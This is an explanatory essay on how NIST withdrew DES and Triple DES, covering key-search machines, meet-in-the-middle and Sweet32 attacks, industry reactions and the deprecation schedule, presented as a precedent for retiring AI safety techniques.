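# The retirement of Triple DES as a precedent for withdrawing AI safety techniques

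## What Triple DES is and why it was adopted

Triple DES is an encryption method that the US government approved as a stopgap in 1999 and allowed for new encryption until the end of 2023. When a protective method is known to be flawed, the people responsible for it have to decide when to withdraw it and work out how long the withdrawal will take. The retirement of Triple DES is a well-documented example of this problem. AI companies face the same problem with the techniques they use to keep their systems' behaviour acceptable.

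Triple DES is a block cipher, which means it cuts data into blocks of a fixed size and scrambles each block using a secret key, a string of random bits. Only someone who has the key can turn the scrambled block (the ciphertext) back into the original (the plaintext). The procedure is public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. An attacker can always try one key after another. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try.

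In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, sets the rules on which ciphers the federal government may use for sensitive but unclassified data. The rules bind federal agencies, their contractors and anyone else who processes information on the government's behalf. They are voluntary for everyone else, according to *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (Barker and Mouha, 2017), NIST's specification of Triple DES, which it calls TDEA. In 1999, the head of a federal agency could waive a standard if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset.

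### DES and the search for its keys

Triple DES runs an older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), three times. IBM designed DES, the National Security Agency (NSA) modified it, and NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, issued it as a federal standard in 1977. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* describes the work as a joint effort by staff of all three. DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. The financial industry adopted it after it became an American national standard in 1981, and other users followed. By December 1997, one survey had found DES in 466 American and 281 foreign products, between a third and half of the market, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties organisation.

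A 56-bit key allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities, which critics thought from the beginning was too few. Mitchell (2016), in *On the security of 2-key triple DES*, recounts that the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman sketched a special-purpose machine in 1977 that could find a DES key within a day. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published plans for one that would cost a million dollars. NIST nonetheless reaffirmed DES at each periodic review, in 1983, 1987 and 1993. In 1993 it judged that the key would stay long enough for the expected life of the standard, and that users who came to need more security could run DES three times with different keys. Tripling was therefore the official fallback years before anyone publicly broke a DES key.

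RSA, an encryption company, then held a series of public contests to show how weak DES had become. It published encrypted messages and offered prizes for finding the keys. A network of volunteers' computers solved the first challenge in 1997 after 96 days. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the NSA both cited the effort this had taken as evidence that such searches were impractical. Early in 1998 another network solved a later challenge in 39 days.

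EFF set out to refute the officials by building a machine. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) explains that Wiener's paper design had failed to bring the issue into public debate and that people were still deploying DES. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to about 1,500 custom chips, each containing many copies of a simple search circuit. The circuits discarded nearly all the wrong keys, and software on the computer checked the few that were left. The project had a budget of about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time.

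On 13 July 1998 the machine began work on RSA's current challenge. It found the key 56 hours later, after trying 24.8% of the possible keys at an average of 88 billion a second. This was somewhat lucky, since an average search has to cover half the keys, and NIST pointed out that the typical time would be twice as long. EFF (1999) announced that the machine and a worldwide network of computers together solved the next challenge in January 1999 in nearly 23 hours, at more than 240 billion keys a second.

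Cryptographers learned nothing new about DES from any of this. Bruce Schneier, who had supplied test problems for the machine, said they had known for years that someone could build one, and that the news was how cheap and easy it had been. But NIST changed its position. After the first contest, it had advised agencies that DES, properly used, was still adequate for many purposes. Its February 1999 bulletin, *Enhancements To Data Encryption And Digital Signature Federal Standards*, cited the $250,000 machine and said that NIST could no longer support DES for many applications. The episode is more interesting as a precedent because NIST acted after a demonstration, and Mitchell knows of no public case in which the short key led to a significant compromise.

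### Why NIST tripled DES before replacing it

By then NIST had been looking for an entirely new cipher, the future Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for two years, but it did not expect to have one soon because, as the bulletin explained, experts need a long time to gain confidence in a new encryption algorithm. Nobody can prove that a practical block cipher is secure, so experts come to trust one after capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. In 1999 DES had two decades of such failed attempts behind it. The contest winners had found keys by trying them one by one, not by exploiting a fault in the way DES scrambles data, so a longer key would fix the weakness without changing the well-studied part. EFF similarly recommended Triple DES with three keys as an obvious choice and warned that other common ciphers, having had less scrutiny, were more likely to have undiscovered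 flaws.

There were practical attractions as well. The financial industry, with NIST's help, had already written a national standard for Triple DES, and the new method could possibly run on the hardware that people already owned. Its designers had also arranged the three steps so that old and new equipment could work together. Write P for a block of plaintext and C for the ciphertext, and let E₁ mean DES encryption with the first key and D₂ DES decryption with the second. Triple DES is then

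C = E₃(D₂(E₁(P)))

and the recipient undoes the steps in reverse order:

P = D₁(E₂(D₃(C)))

Decrypting in the middle step does not weaken the cipher, because decrypting with a different key from the one that encrypted the block scrambles it further. It also makes Triple DES compatible with single DES. When all three keys are the same, the second step cancels the first, leaving a single DES encryption. A bank could install Triple DES equipment, load the same key three times, and keep exchanging messages with partners who still used single DES until those partners were ready to change.

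NIST built this into its policy. Under NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), which took effect in March 2000, Triple DES became the government's preferred cipher of its type, and agencies could keep single DES only in legacy systems. If they bought new equipment to support those systems, they were to choose, where feasible, Triple DES products set to behave like single DES. The proposal had met almost no resistance: the few comments that NIST received all supported the change. (The compatibility setting offers no more protection than DES itself, and the later specification by Barker and Mouha forbids three identical keys.)

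Triple DES is slower than DES because it runs the cipher three times. It also kept DES's 64-bit block. NIST acknowledged in its *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) that this block size exposes information once a single set of keys has encrypted too much data.

### How much strength the extra keys add

Triple DES uses three 56-bit keys, 168 bits in total, but its security strength is well below 168 bits. Security strength is the estimated amount of work needed to break a cipher. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* defines a cipher as having a strength of n bits if breaking it takes about as much work as trying every key of a cipher with an n-bit key and no shortcuts. This takes roughly 2^n operations, or half as many on average. DES has a strength of 56 bits, equal to its key length, because the practical attack is to try every key. Strength and key length differ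 when a cipher encrypts the same block several times.

Double DES shows why, and also why the standard bodies went straight from one run to three. Suppose that a sender encrypts each block twice, with two independent keys:

C = E₂(E₁(P))

The two keys have 112 bits between them, so an attacker who tried every pair would need up to 2^112 attempts. Diffie and Hellman pointed out in 1977 that there is a much faster way, now called the meet-in-the-middle attack. It assumes that the attacker knows the plaintext of at least one encrypted block, which is often realistic, because files and messages tend to begin in predictable ways. Between the two encryptions the block passes through an intermediate value, and the attacker can reach that value from both ends:

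1. Encrypt the known plaintext under each of the 2^56 possible first keys, and store the results in a table.
2. Decrypt the matching ciphertext under each of the 2^56 possible second keys, and look up each result in the table.
3. Wherever the two sides agree, take that pair of keys as a candidate and test it on another known block.

Together, the two searches take 2^56 + 2^56 = 2^57 operations, rather than the 2^112 the sender had hoped for. This is only twice the work of breaking single DES, so the second key adds one bit of strength. The attacker also has to store a table of 2^56 entries, which at eight bytes each would fill about 576 million gigabytes. Strength estimates usually count operations and ignore storage, so they understate the difficulty of an attack that needs this much of it.

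The same attack works against three independent keys but gains much less. Wherever the attacker chooses to meet in the middle, one layer of DES lies on one side and two lie on the other. Searching the single layer takes 2^56 operations, but the double layer has two unknown keys, so the attacker must try all 2^112 combinations. Three-key Triple DES therefore has a strength of about 112 bits, even though its keys total 168 bits. That is still far out of reach of exhaustive search. At the pace of EFF's machine in 1998, 2^112 trials would take nearly two quadrillion years.

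Many users adopted a two-key form of Triple DES instead of the three-key form. Walter Tuchman, who directed cryptographic work at IBM, proposed it in 1978. The first and third keys are the same, so users store and transmit only 112 bits of key, as for double DES, but two-key Triple DES resists the simple meet-in-the-middle attack much better. However, the repeated key allows other attacks that are faster than trying every key. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one in 1981 and concluded that people should always use three keys. Their attack was hard to apply because the attacker had to choose the plaintexts that the victim encrypted.

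In 1990 Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener found a more practical attack, for which it is enough to know some plaintexts. Mitchell sets out the arithmetic. The attacker guesses a 64-bit value and hopes that one of n known blocks took exactly that value after its first encryption. If the guess is right, the two keys can again be searched for separately, and testing one guess costs about 2^57 DES operations. The chance that a guess is right is about n in 2^64. On average the attack therefore takes

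2^57 × 2^64 / n = 2^121 / n

operations, and it gets cheaper as the attacker collects more data. With 2^32 known blocks, about four billion, it takes 2^89 operations. It would take around two trillion known blocks to bring the figure down to 2^80, so 80 bits passed for a conservative estimate of the two-key form's strength. Users also took comfort in the thought that they could limit n by changing their keys often.

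Mitchell disputes both points. He shows that the attack works just as well on blocks that the victim encrypted under many different keys, although the attacker can't choose which of those keys to recover. Changing keys frequently limits how much a successful attacker can read, but it doesn't make the attack harder. He concludes that, with some further improvements to the attack, 80 bits is no longer a conservative estimate of the cipher's security, and that the remaining margin is slim, although the cipher is not completely broken. NIST now lists two-key Triple DES at 80 bits or less, which it regards as inadequate.

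| Cipher | Key length in bits | Approximate security strength in bits |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 56 | 56 |
| Double DES | 112 | 57 |
| Two-key Triple DES | 112 | 80 or less |
| Three-key Triple DES | 168 | 112 |
| AES with its shortest key | 128 | 128 |

### AES and the "interim replacement"

The search for AES took nearly five years from NIST's announcement in January 1997. NIST called for designs that September. According to the *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, candidates had to encrypt blocks of at least 128 bits, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and be available worldwide without royalties. Fifteen designs qualified in August 1998. Cryptographers then spent two years attacking them and comparing their speed on everything from personal computers to smart cards. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and chose a Belgian design called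 Rijndael in October 2000. The standard was approved in November 2001. Smid, who led the responsible group at NIST, describes a cooperative effort by government, industry and academia in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). Such a thorough process could hardly have finished in time to help the agencies that NIST had told in early 1999 to plan their move away from DES.

Triple DES was meant to cover that gap. In its 1999 approval notice, NIST expected the cipher to protect federal agencies until AES became available, "probably in 2001", and this forecast was correct. NIST also expected the two ciphers to coexist so that agencies could move to AES gradually, but it set no end date. In *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher*, published after AES was approved, Barker (2004) expected the coexistence to last through 2030.

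Single DES was withdrawn before Triple DES. NIST's *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004) proposed to allow DES only as a component of Triple DES, and encouraged agencies to use the faster and stronger AES. The proposal came seven years after the first public search for a DES key, and six years after a small nonprofit had shown that it could read DES messages within days. Fifteen organisations and individuals commented, and seven of them supported the withdrawal. Five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised problems of transition or asked for continued use to be allowed in some form. The remaining three opposed the plan because they and others had invested heavily in DES.

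NIST went ahead with the withdrawal in May 2005. In its replies to the comments, printed in the Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005), it also settled the standing of Triple DES for the years that followed. NIST considered both AES and three-key Triple DES adequate for many years to come, but found Triple DES less efficient and slightly less secure. To steer users towards AES, it specified AES in a federal standard and Triple DES only in a recommendation. This was a mild signal, since organisations with working Triple DES equipment could see from the same document that they had years before they needed to replace it.

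In its notice withdrawing the specification, NIST described Triple DES as "an interim replacement" for DES. NIST allowed it for new encryption for 22 years after AES arrived, deprecating it only in 2019 and disallowing that use after 2023.

### What counts as an AI safety technique

DES stayed in service long after cryptographers had published its weakness. The same can happen to AI safety techniques, which are the training methods, filters and tests that developers rely on to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. In training on human preferences, for example, people compare a model's answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Filters are separate programs, added around a finished model, that check what users type and what the model returns, and block material in forbidden categories, such as instructions for making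 weapons. Developers also test a model before releasing it, for instance by giving it a large set of harmful requests and counting how often it complies.

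## The block-size weakness and the 2016 demonstration

The 112-bit strength of three-key Triple DES measures the work needed to find its keys. But an eavesdropper can learn something about the plaintext without any key by waiting for two encrypted blocks to match, which happens sooner when blocks are smaller. Triple DES kept the 64-bit block of DES, so running the cipher three times did not reduce this weakness. Cryptographers had known of it for decades when Bhargavan and Leurent, two researchers at the French institute Inria, used it to recover secrets from encrypted internet traffic. They described the attack, which they named Sweet32, in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (2016).

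### Why a small block limits the data under one key

Under a given key, a block cipher always turns the same plaintext block into the same ciphertext block. If software encrypted each block of a message separately, an onlooker could see wherever the message repeated itself. Software therefore combines the blocks according to a rule, which cryptographers call a mode of operation. A common one is cipher block chaining (CBC). It mixes each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block and encrypts the mixture. The mixing operation is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If Pᵢ is the plaintext block at position i, Cᵢ the ciphertext block and E encryption under the key, then

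Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

The mixture looks random, so repetitions in the message no longer show. However, a 64-bit block has only 2^64 possible values, and sooner or later a ciphertext block at some position j will equal an earlier one at position i. Different inputs always give different outputs under the same key, so the two inputs must also have been equal:

Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ = Pⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

which rearranges to

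Pᵢ ⊕ Pⱼ = Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

Both blocks on the right were visible on the network, so anyone who recorded them can compute the left side, the XOR of two plaintext blocks. If they already know one of those plaintext blocks, they can immediately compute the other.

Since 2^64 is about 18 billion billion, one might expect coincidences to be extremely rare. They come much sooner than that, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing two who share a birthday. What matters is the number of pairs. Twenty-three people form 253 pairs, and D blocks form about D²/2. Each pair of n-bit blocks matches with a probability of 1 in 2^n, so the expected number of matches is about D²/2^(n+1), and the probability of at least one match is about

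1 − exp(−D² / 2^(n+1))

For a cipher with n-bit blocks, the birthday bound is 2^(n/2) blocks. If that much data is encrypted under one key, the probability that two ciphertext blocks match is 0.39. For a 64-bit block, the bound is 2^32 blocks, about four billion, or 32 GB of data. Well below the bound, doubling the data quadruples the probability of a match. Above it, a match soon becomes nearly certain.

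| Data encrypted under one key | Chance of a coincidence, 64-bit blocks | Chance of a coincidence, 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MB (2^20 blocks of 64 bits) | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 2^91 |
| 1 GB | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2^77 |
| 8 GB | 3% | 1 in 2^71 |
| 32 GB (2^32 blocks of 64 bits) | 39% | 1 in 2^67 |
| 64 GB | 86% | 1 in 2^65 |

The formula depends on the block size and the amount of data, but not on the key length. The *Sweet32* website (2016) explains that the attack works against Triple DES with three independent keys, and against Blowfish, another 64-bit cipher, with a key of any length. It would work equally well against a 64-bit cipher with no other flaw.

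AES has the same kind of limit, but its 128-bit block raises it to about 256 exabytes. Bhargavan and Leurent compare this with the forecast traffic of the whole internet in 2016, which was about four times as much. No ordinary user will send 256 exabytes under one key, whereas a fast connection in 2016 could reach the Triple DES limit of 32 GB in less than an hour.

### Warnings that changed little

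Specialists already knew about this weakness. In 2006 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, warned developers of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, not to encrypt too many blocks under the same key. It named Triple DES among the older ciphers with small blocks. In *Against Rekeying*, a 2010 discussion on a cryptography mailing list about whether to change keys during a connection, one contributor wrote that with 64-bit blocks, the volume of data was a much better reason to change keys than any worry about the key itself, and that a cipher with a larger block was a better solution still.

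The warnings became weaker as they passed from research into standards and software. Bhargavan and Leurent compared the successive versions in the slides for their conference talk. In 2011 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway wrote that users of 64-bit ciphers needed to change keys often enough to stay far below 2^32 blocks under each key. A 2014 document from the international standards body ISO set the maximum at 2^32 blocks and described the cipher as safe up to that point, where the chance of a coincidence is already 39%. Web browsers and the software libraries they relied on set no limit.

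Changing keys just before the bound, as ISO advised, is a weak defence. In one of Bhargavan and Leurent's examples, an eavesdropper needs 256 GB of traffic if the key never changes and about 4 TB, 16 times as much, if it changes at the ISO limit. That amount is still feasible to collect. If the key changes after every megabyte, the two sides can exchange about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) before such attacks become a concern.

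The most detailed warning came from McGrew (2012), an engineer at the network equipment company Cisco. In *Impossible plaintext cryptanalysis and probable-plaintext collision attacks of 64-bit block cipher modes*, he observed that few people appreciated how security declines near the birthday bound, although some systems were operating there. When he presented the work in 2013, he estimated that a connection that changed its key once a day would leak a few bits of plaintext a day at one megabit per second and millions at one gigabit per second. The leak grows with the square of the data, so a connection a thousand times faster leaks a million times as much. A cipher that was adequate for the networks of 1999 could therefore become inadequate as networks got faster, even if no one discovered anything new about it.

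McGrew also showed that an eavesdropper does not need to know a plaintext block exactly. In ordinary text, one bit of every byte is fixed. If a block of text coincides with a block containing a network address, this bit alone can reveal which of three common ranges the address is in. He proposed changing keys early. With a new key every 2^20 blocks, or 8 MB, a user could encrypt about 8 TB before expecting to leak a single bit. NIST later lowered its limit for Triple DES to the same 2^20 blocks.

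McGrew's analysis led to new recommendations for IPsec, a protocol that companies use to connect their networks, but Bhargavan and Leurent found no significant change in how people used 64-bit ciphers. They suggest this was mainly because nobody had carried out such an attack on a popular protocol under realistic conditions. This is plausible and fits what happened with DES, where the published design of a key-search machine had persuaded few people until EFF built one.

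### What the Sweet32 experiments recovered

The XOR of two random blocks is usually worthless, but it becomes valuable when a connection repeatedly sends the same secret surrounded by text that the eavesdropper can predict. Web browsing fits this description. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a short secret string that the browser attaches to every later request. The rest of each request is largely standard text. Anyone who obtains the cookie can act as the logged-in user.

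The experiments needed much more than 32 GB because few collisions, or pairs of identical ciphertext blocks, were useful. A collision helps only if it pairs a block of the secret with a known block. Each request was about 4 kB long, or 512 blocks, and the secret occupied two of these, so each secret block was involved in about one collision in 256. The first collision could be expected after about 40 GB, but recovering both blocks required several hundred collisions and an expected 785 GB.

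They ran two experiments. One targeted a web connection protected by TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The connection used Triple DES and ran between a then-current developer version of Firefox and a Windows server from 2003 with default settings and all recommended updates. The other targeted OpenVPN, a popular program for creating virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels between computers. OpenVPN's default cipher was Blowfish.

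| | Web connection | VPN tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Triple DES | Blowfish |
| Secret recovered | 16-byte session cookie | 16-byte login token containing a password |
| Expected traffic and time | 785 GB, 38 hours | 785 GB, 19 hours |
| Traffic and time in the actual run | 610 GB, 30.5 hours | 705 GB, 18.6 hours |

The VPN run was faster because the browser sent nearly twice as many requests per second. By luck, both runs needed less data than expected, so 785 GB is the better guide to the attack's difficulty. Sorting the recorded blocks to find the matches took only about four hours. Collecting the traffic was harder, because the attacker had to observe the victim's connection for a day or more and keep the victim's browser sending requests throughout.

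The success against Blowfish is useful evidence that the weakness comes from the block size, because Blowfish and Triple DES have little else in common. The VPN result also had wider reach. Bhargavan and Leurent judged that it affected a majority of OpenVPN connections, since so many people kept the default cipher. Their demonstration used a configuration that never changed the key. They estimated that the same attack would take 32 days in OpenVPN's other configuration, which changed the key every hour.

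"On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers" compared its results with those for RC4, an older cipher that browser makers had recently abandoned. The only fully implemented attack on RC4 in TLS had taken 75 hours. Measured by attack time, Triple DES, which had become the usual fallback after RC4, was no safer than RC4.

### How much traffic still used Triple DES

When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports and the server selects one. A site can therefore support Triple DES for years and hardly ever use it. In February 2016, Bhargavan and Leurent scanned the million most popular websites and found that 86% of those with secure connections supported Triple DES. The figure was 93% among the top thousand. They also found that only 1% to 2% of connections used it. Microsoft reported 1.2% for its browsers and Google 1.1% for Chrome.

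Triple DES was widely supported for historical reasons. It was the only cipher that every implementation of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had to include. Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which many people still ran after Microsoft stopped supporting them, did not offer AES by default. The practice of ranking ciphers by key length also contributed. Until 2014, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, sorted its list of strong ciphers this way, which put Triple DES, with its nominal 168-bit key, above AES with a 128-bit key.

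The researchers tested 11,483 servers belonging to the 10,000 most popular sites. They found 226 that selected Triple DES with a modern browser, and 72 of these, or 0.6% of those tested, also accepted at least 800,000 requests on one connection. They concluded that at least 0.6% of secure web connections were vulnerable. But the full attack needed around 200 million requests. A server that accepts 800,000 may well accept 200 million, since some servers had no limit, but the researchers did not confirm this, so the 0.6% is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

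Firefox's usage statistics are useful to anyone planning to retire a method. In February 2015 its developer, Mozilla, stopped offering the RC4 cipher except as a last resort, and Triple DES use rose twelvefold from one version of the browser to the next.

| Firefox version | Release | RC4 | Triple DES | AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | January 2015 | 20.4% | 0.15% | 79.4% |
| 36 | February 2015 | 0.20% | 1.81% | 98.0% |
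| 45 | March 2016 | none | 1.13% | 98.9% |

The servers responsible ranked RC4 first, then Triple DES, then AES. When the browser dropped RC4, they automatically switched to Triple DES. RC4's share of connections fell by about 20 percentage points between the two versions, with roughly 18.6 points going to AES and 1.7 to Triple DES. The withdrawal therefore worked for more than nine in ten of these connections, but the rest moved to another weak cipher that had received less attention. Mozilla itself had begun advising server operators to use Triple DES instead of RC4 as the backup. A year later, most of the connections that had moved to Triple DES were still using it.

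### Why practitioners tolerated a known flaw

Bhargavan and Leurent give three reasons why practitioners keep a method after cryptographers have found a theoretical weakness in it. One is that an old cipher is normally used only when one side of a connection has nothing better, and weak encryption is still better than none. This mattered to a shop whose customers ran Windows XP, because removing both RC4 and Triple DES meant turning those customers away.

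Bhargavan and Leurent found that 1.9% of the 100,000 most popular sites would use Triple DES with a modern browser. More than half of these, about 1.1% of the 100,000, also supported AES, a better cipher, and could have switched to it by changing a setting. The earlier FREAK and Logjam attacks had also shown that an attacker could sometimes make two modern computers use an obsolete algorithm. Bhargavan and Leurent found one way to force a connection to use Triple DES, but they acknowledge that it did not make their full attack possible.

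Practitioners also argue that an attack may not apply to the way a protocol uses the cipher, or may need too much computation. But Bhargavan and Leurent list nine attacks on TLS, beginning with BEAST in 2011, that overcame similar doubts. In each case, cryptographers had known about the underlying weakness for years or decades and practitioners had considered it impractical to exploit, until academic researchers with ordinary resources showed that modern computers and networks were fast enough. The list contains only successful attacks, so it doesn't show what proportion of theoretical weaknesses eventually become practical.

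The remaining reason is that an attack may require knowledge of the plaintext that is hard to get. This argument is weak for web traffic because much of it is predictable. The researchers also extended their web experiment to test how little known plaintext would be enough. After 65 hours and 1.3 TB of traffic, they could recover 492 of the 510 blocks in the repeated message from a single known block.

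Together these reasons amount to a policy of keeping the old method until someone demonstrates an attack on it as it is commonly used. Bhargavan and Leurent call this defence "fatally flawed" and say that, once a concrete attack exists, the only safe response is to remove the cipher from all software. Their practical recommendations were milder, evidently because they recognised that some users could not switch at once. They asked server operators to prefer AES, and browser makers to offer Triple DES only as a last resort and to limit how much data it encrypted on one connection. The time users need to switch is also the main objection to waiting for a demonstration, because if replacement takes years, the slowest users will still depend on the old method long after the attack is public.

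### The view that little had changed

Many people in the industry saw no emergency. SafeLogic sells encryption software approved for government use. On the day of the announcement, its employee Mark Minnoch told customers in *How Does the SWEET32 Issue Affect SafeLogic's FIPS Modules?* (2016) that Triple DES was no "less secure than it was yesterday" and that they did not need to turn it off. Red Hat's *SWEET32*, an advisory for users of its version of Linux, rated the problem moderate and required no action because recent versions already preferred AES. In *I Got 99 Problems, But SWEET32 Isn't One* (2016), a SecurityWeek columnist gave the attack one point out of ten for exploitability and predicted that nobody would ever see it outside a laboratory.

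The security engineer David Wong's attempt to reproduce the result, described in *About Sweet32* (2016), supported this view. With normal browsers he managed only a very small fraction of the reported request rate. The developer version of Firefox was much faster, but he still never reached the 2,000 requests per second that the researchers had reported as their maximum. He called the attack highly impractical because a victim would have to leave a malicious page running for dozens of hours, though he thought it should be taken seriously for other protocols and faster networks. The consultancy NCC Group made a similar distinction in its note *sweet32*, which said that the 38-hour attack on web traffic could be considered impractical but the one on OpenVPN was far more damaging.

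The sceptics' forecast about web traffic has held up. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reassessed the flaw in May 2026, and its entry in CIRCL's *CVE-2016-2183* (2016), a public vulnerability record, still lists only a proof of concept. OpenCVE's *CVE 2016 2183* (2016), another such record, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 but does not mark it as known to be exploited. These records cover only attacks that someone has noticed and reported, so an intelligence service could have used the flaw without being detected. Still, ten years without a reported case supports those who advised against panic. The SecurityWeek columnist's point that attackers had many easier ways to steal a session cookie was a good reason to expect this.

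Minnoch's remark about yesterday is correct but beside the point. The cipher and the formula for coincidences had not changed, but users had learned how little time and equipment it took to turn coincidences into a stolen login. The protection had been shrinking for years as connections became faster, so the announcement was a late measurement of a risk that users already faced and that may already have been serious the day before.

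A low chance of attack does not justify keeping a method that is easy to replace. AES was more secure than Triple DES, and it was usually faster because most desktop and server processors had dedicated circuits for it. This explains why several organisations rated the problem as minor and still told people to abandon Triple DES. Red Hat advised disabling it completely. The OpenSSL developers rated the issue "low" but wrote in *The SWEET32 issue, CVE-2016-2183* (2016) that Triple DES should now be considered as bad as RC4. They left it out of the standard build of their new version, due the next day. In the older versions, they only moved it from the "high" to the "medium" security group and kept it among the default ciphers. They called this a compromise, made because so many people depended on those versions.

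In Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2016), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the demonstration "not an earthshaking result" but wrote that even semi-practical attacks on standard encryption were a big problem and needed fixing. His view fits the evidence better than either alarm or dismissal.

Browser makers could have switched Triple DES off most quickly, but they decided against it. About 1% of their users' connections still relied on it, and they considered that too many websites to break. Instead they looked at limiting the data per connection, or offering the cipher only when AES had failed. Some specialists had not realised that browsers still supported it. The day after the announcement, in the IETF mailing list discussion *3DES diediedie* (2016), Wong opposed a formal standard against 64-bit ciphers and asked which browsers still used them. Eric Rescorla replied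 that he believed all the major ones supported Triple DES. Stephen Farrell pointed out that the IETF already advised against ciphers with an effective key size below 128 bits, which covered Triple DES to a reasonable extent. The reply was that this advice did not address block size.

Minnoch expected the US government to keep Triple DES approved for the foreseeable future and, at most, to limit the amount of data encrypted under each key. Bhargavan and Leurent soon reported on their website that NIST was planning such a limit and was also working to deprecate the cipher.

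## What NIST decided, on what grounds and by what dates

NIST limited the amount of data, as Minnoch had predicted. Between 2017 and 2024 it also barred Triple DES from new applications, ended its use for encryption and withdrew its specification. The announcement that began this process gave the 64-bit block as the only reason for restricting the form with three different keys.

### The data limits of 2012 and the end of the two-key form

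NIST had warned about the block size since at least 2004, when it advised users in its recommendation on Triple DES not to process more than 2^32 blocks, or 32 GB, under one set of keys. According to the list of revisions in Barker and Mouha, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" in January 2012, which made the same limit a requirement for federal agencies.

The 2012 revision set a much lower limit of 2^20 blocks, or 8 MB, for two-key Triple DES, probably because of the key and not the block size. Van Oorschot and Wiener's attack takes fewer operations as the attacker collects more known blocks. It takes 2^101 operations with 2^20 blocks and 2^89 with 2^32 blocks. Mitchell later found that changing keys does not hinder the attack, so such a limit gives little protection.

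By 2012 NIST was phasing out two-key Triple DES. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) sets out NIST's rules on which methods agencies may use and until when. Agencies needed a security strength of at least 80 bits for new data before 2014 and have needed at least 112 bits since. Two-key Triple DES has a strength of 80 bits or less, so it did not meet the new minimum, but NIST let agencies keep encrypting with it, under restrictions, until the end of 2015. Three-key Triple DES has a strength of 112 bits, so it met the minimum and remained in use.

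### The announcement of July 2017

On 11 July 2017, less than a year after Bhargavan and Leurent published Sweet32, NIST announced that it would retire the three-key form as well. It described how collisions between 64-bit blocks reveal plaintext, and said this weakness was why it had required 128-bit blocks for AES. NIST had therefore understood the problem for about twenty years, but Sweet32 provided new evidence. NIST wrote that the demonstration showed "a serious security vulnerability for many common uses" of the protocols concerned, including secure web connections, and that the existing limit of 2^32 blocks was too high to remove the vulnerability.

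NIST announced that it planned to lower the data limit at once, and to forbid Triple DES in TLS, IPsec and possibly other protocols through separate guidance. It was also drafting a timetable with a final date, and invited suggestions for the timetable until 1 October. In the meantime, it urged all users to move to AES as soon as possible.

### The data limit as an interim measure

The new limit came first because it was the simplest part. NIST published a draft specification within a week of the announcement, and Barker and Mouha completed the final version in November 2017. It reduced the maximum for three-key Triple DES from 2^32 to 2^20 blocks under one set of keys. It also permitted two keys only for data already encrypted that way, which is why some accounts date the end of the two-key form to 2015 and others to 2017.

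The lower limit makes coincidences much less likely for a user who changes keys on schedule. It cut the maximum amount of data per set of keys by a factor of 4,096, and the expected number of coincidences per set, which grows with the square of the data, fell by a factor of about 17 million. A user who sends 32 GB under a single set of keys has a 39% chance of at least one coincidence. Changing keys after every 8 MB reduces that chance to about 1 in 8,000.

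Under the 8 MB limit, heavy traffic requires frequent key changes. A connection running at one gigabit per second sends 8 MB in about 0.07 seconds, so it would need some 15 new sets of keys every second. The encryption company Cryptomathic concluded that Triple DES was no longer of practical use for TLS, IPsec or large files. For users who obeyed it, the limit was close to a ban on heavy traffic, but it made little difference to systems that exchange short messages and change their keys often.

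NIST presented the lower limit as an interim measure, not as a repair that would let people keep the cipher. In *Guidance on TDEA Block Ciphers*, a bulletin from the same month, Barker, Feldman and Witte (2017) explained that the new specification allowed continued use under certain conditions while NIST worked out a final date, and they repeated the advice to move to AES. NIST lowered the limit four months after the announcement. It set the final date twenty months after the announcement, and that date was almost five years away. Without the lower limit, the rules would have permitted 32 GB per set of keys until then.

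In the same revision, Barker and Mouha also deleted a paragraph stating that agencies could use Triple DES through 2030, along with every statement that the government approved the cipher. From then on, the revised document described how Triple DES worked, and a separate document, the rules on transitions, determined whether agencies could use it. This let NIST change the cipher's status without editing its technical description. However, organisations that had planned around 2030 lost that date and had to wait eight months for NIST to propose another.

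### The schedule of 2018 and 2019

NIST proposed the new date on 19 July 2018 in draft rules (Barker and Roginsky, 2018) that became final the following year. According to Cryptomathic's *3DES is Officially Being Retired*, a summary for the company's customers, the draft deprecated Triple DES for new applications and disallowed it after 2023. The company warned that financial firms might struggle with a five-year timetable.

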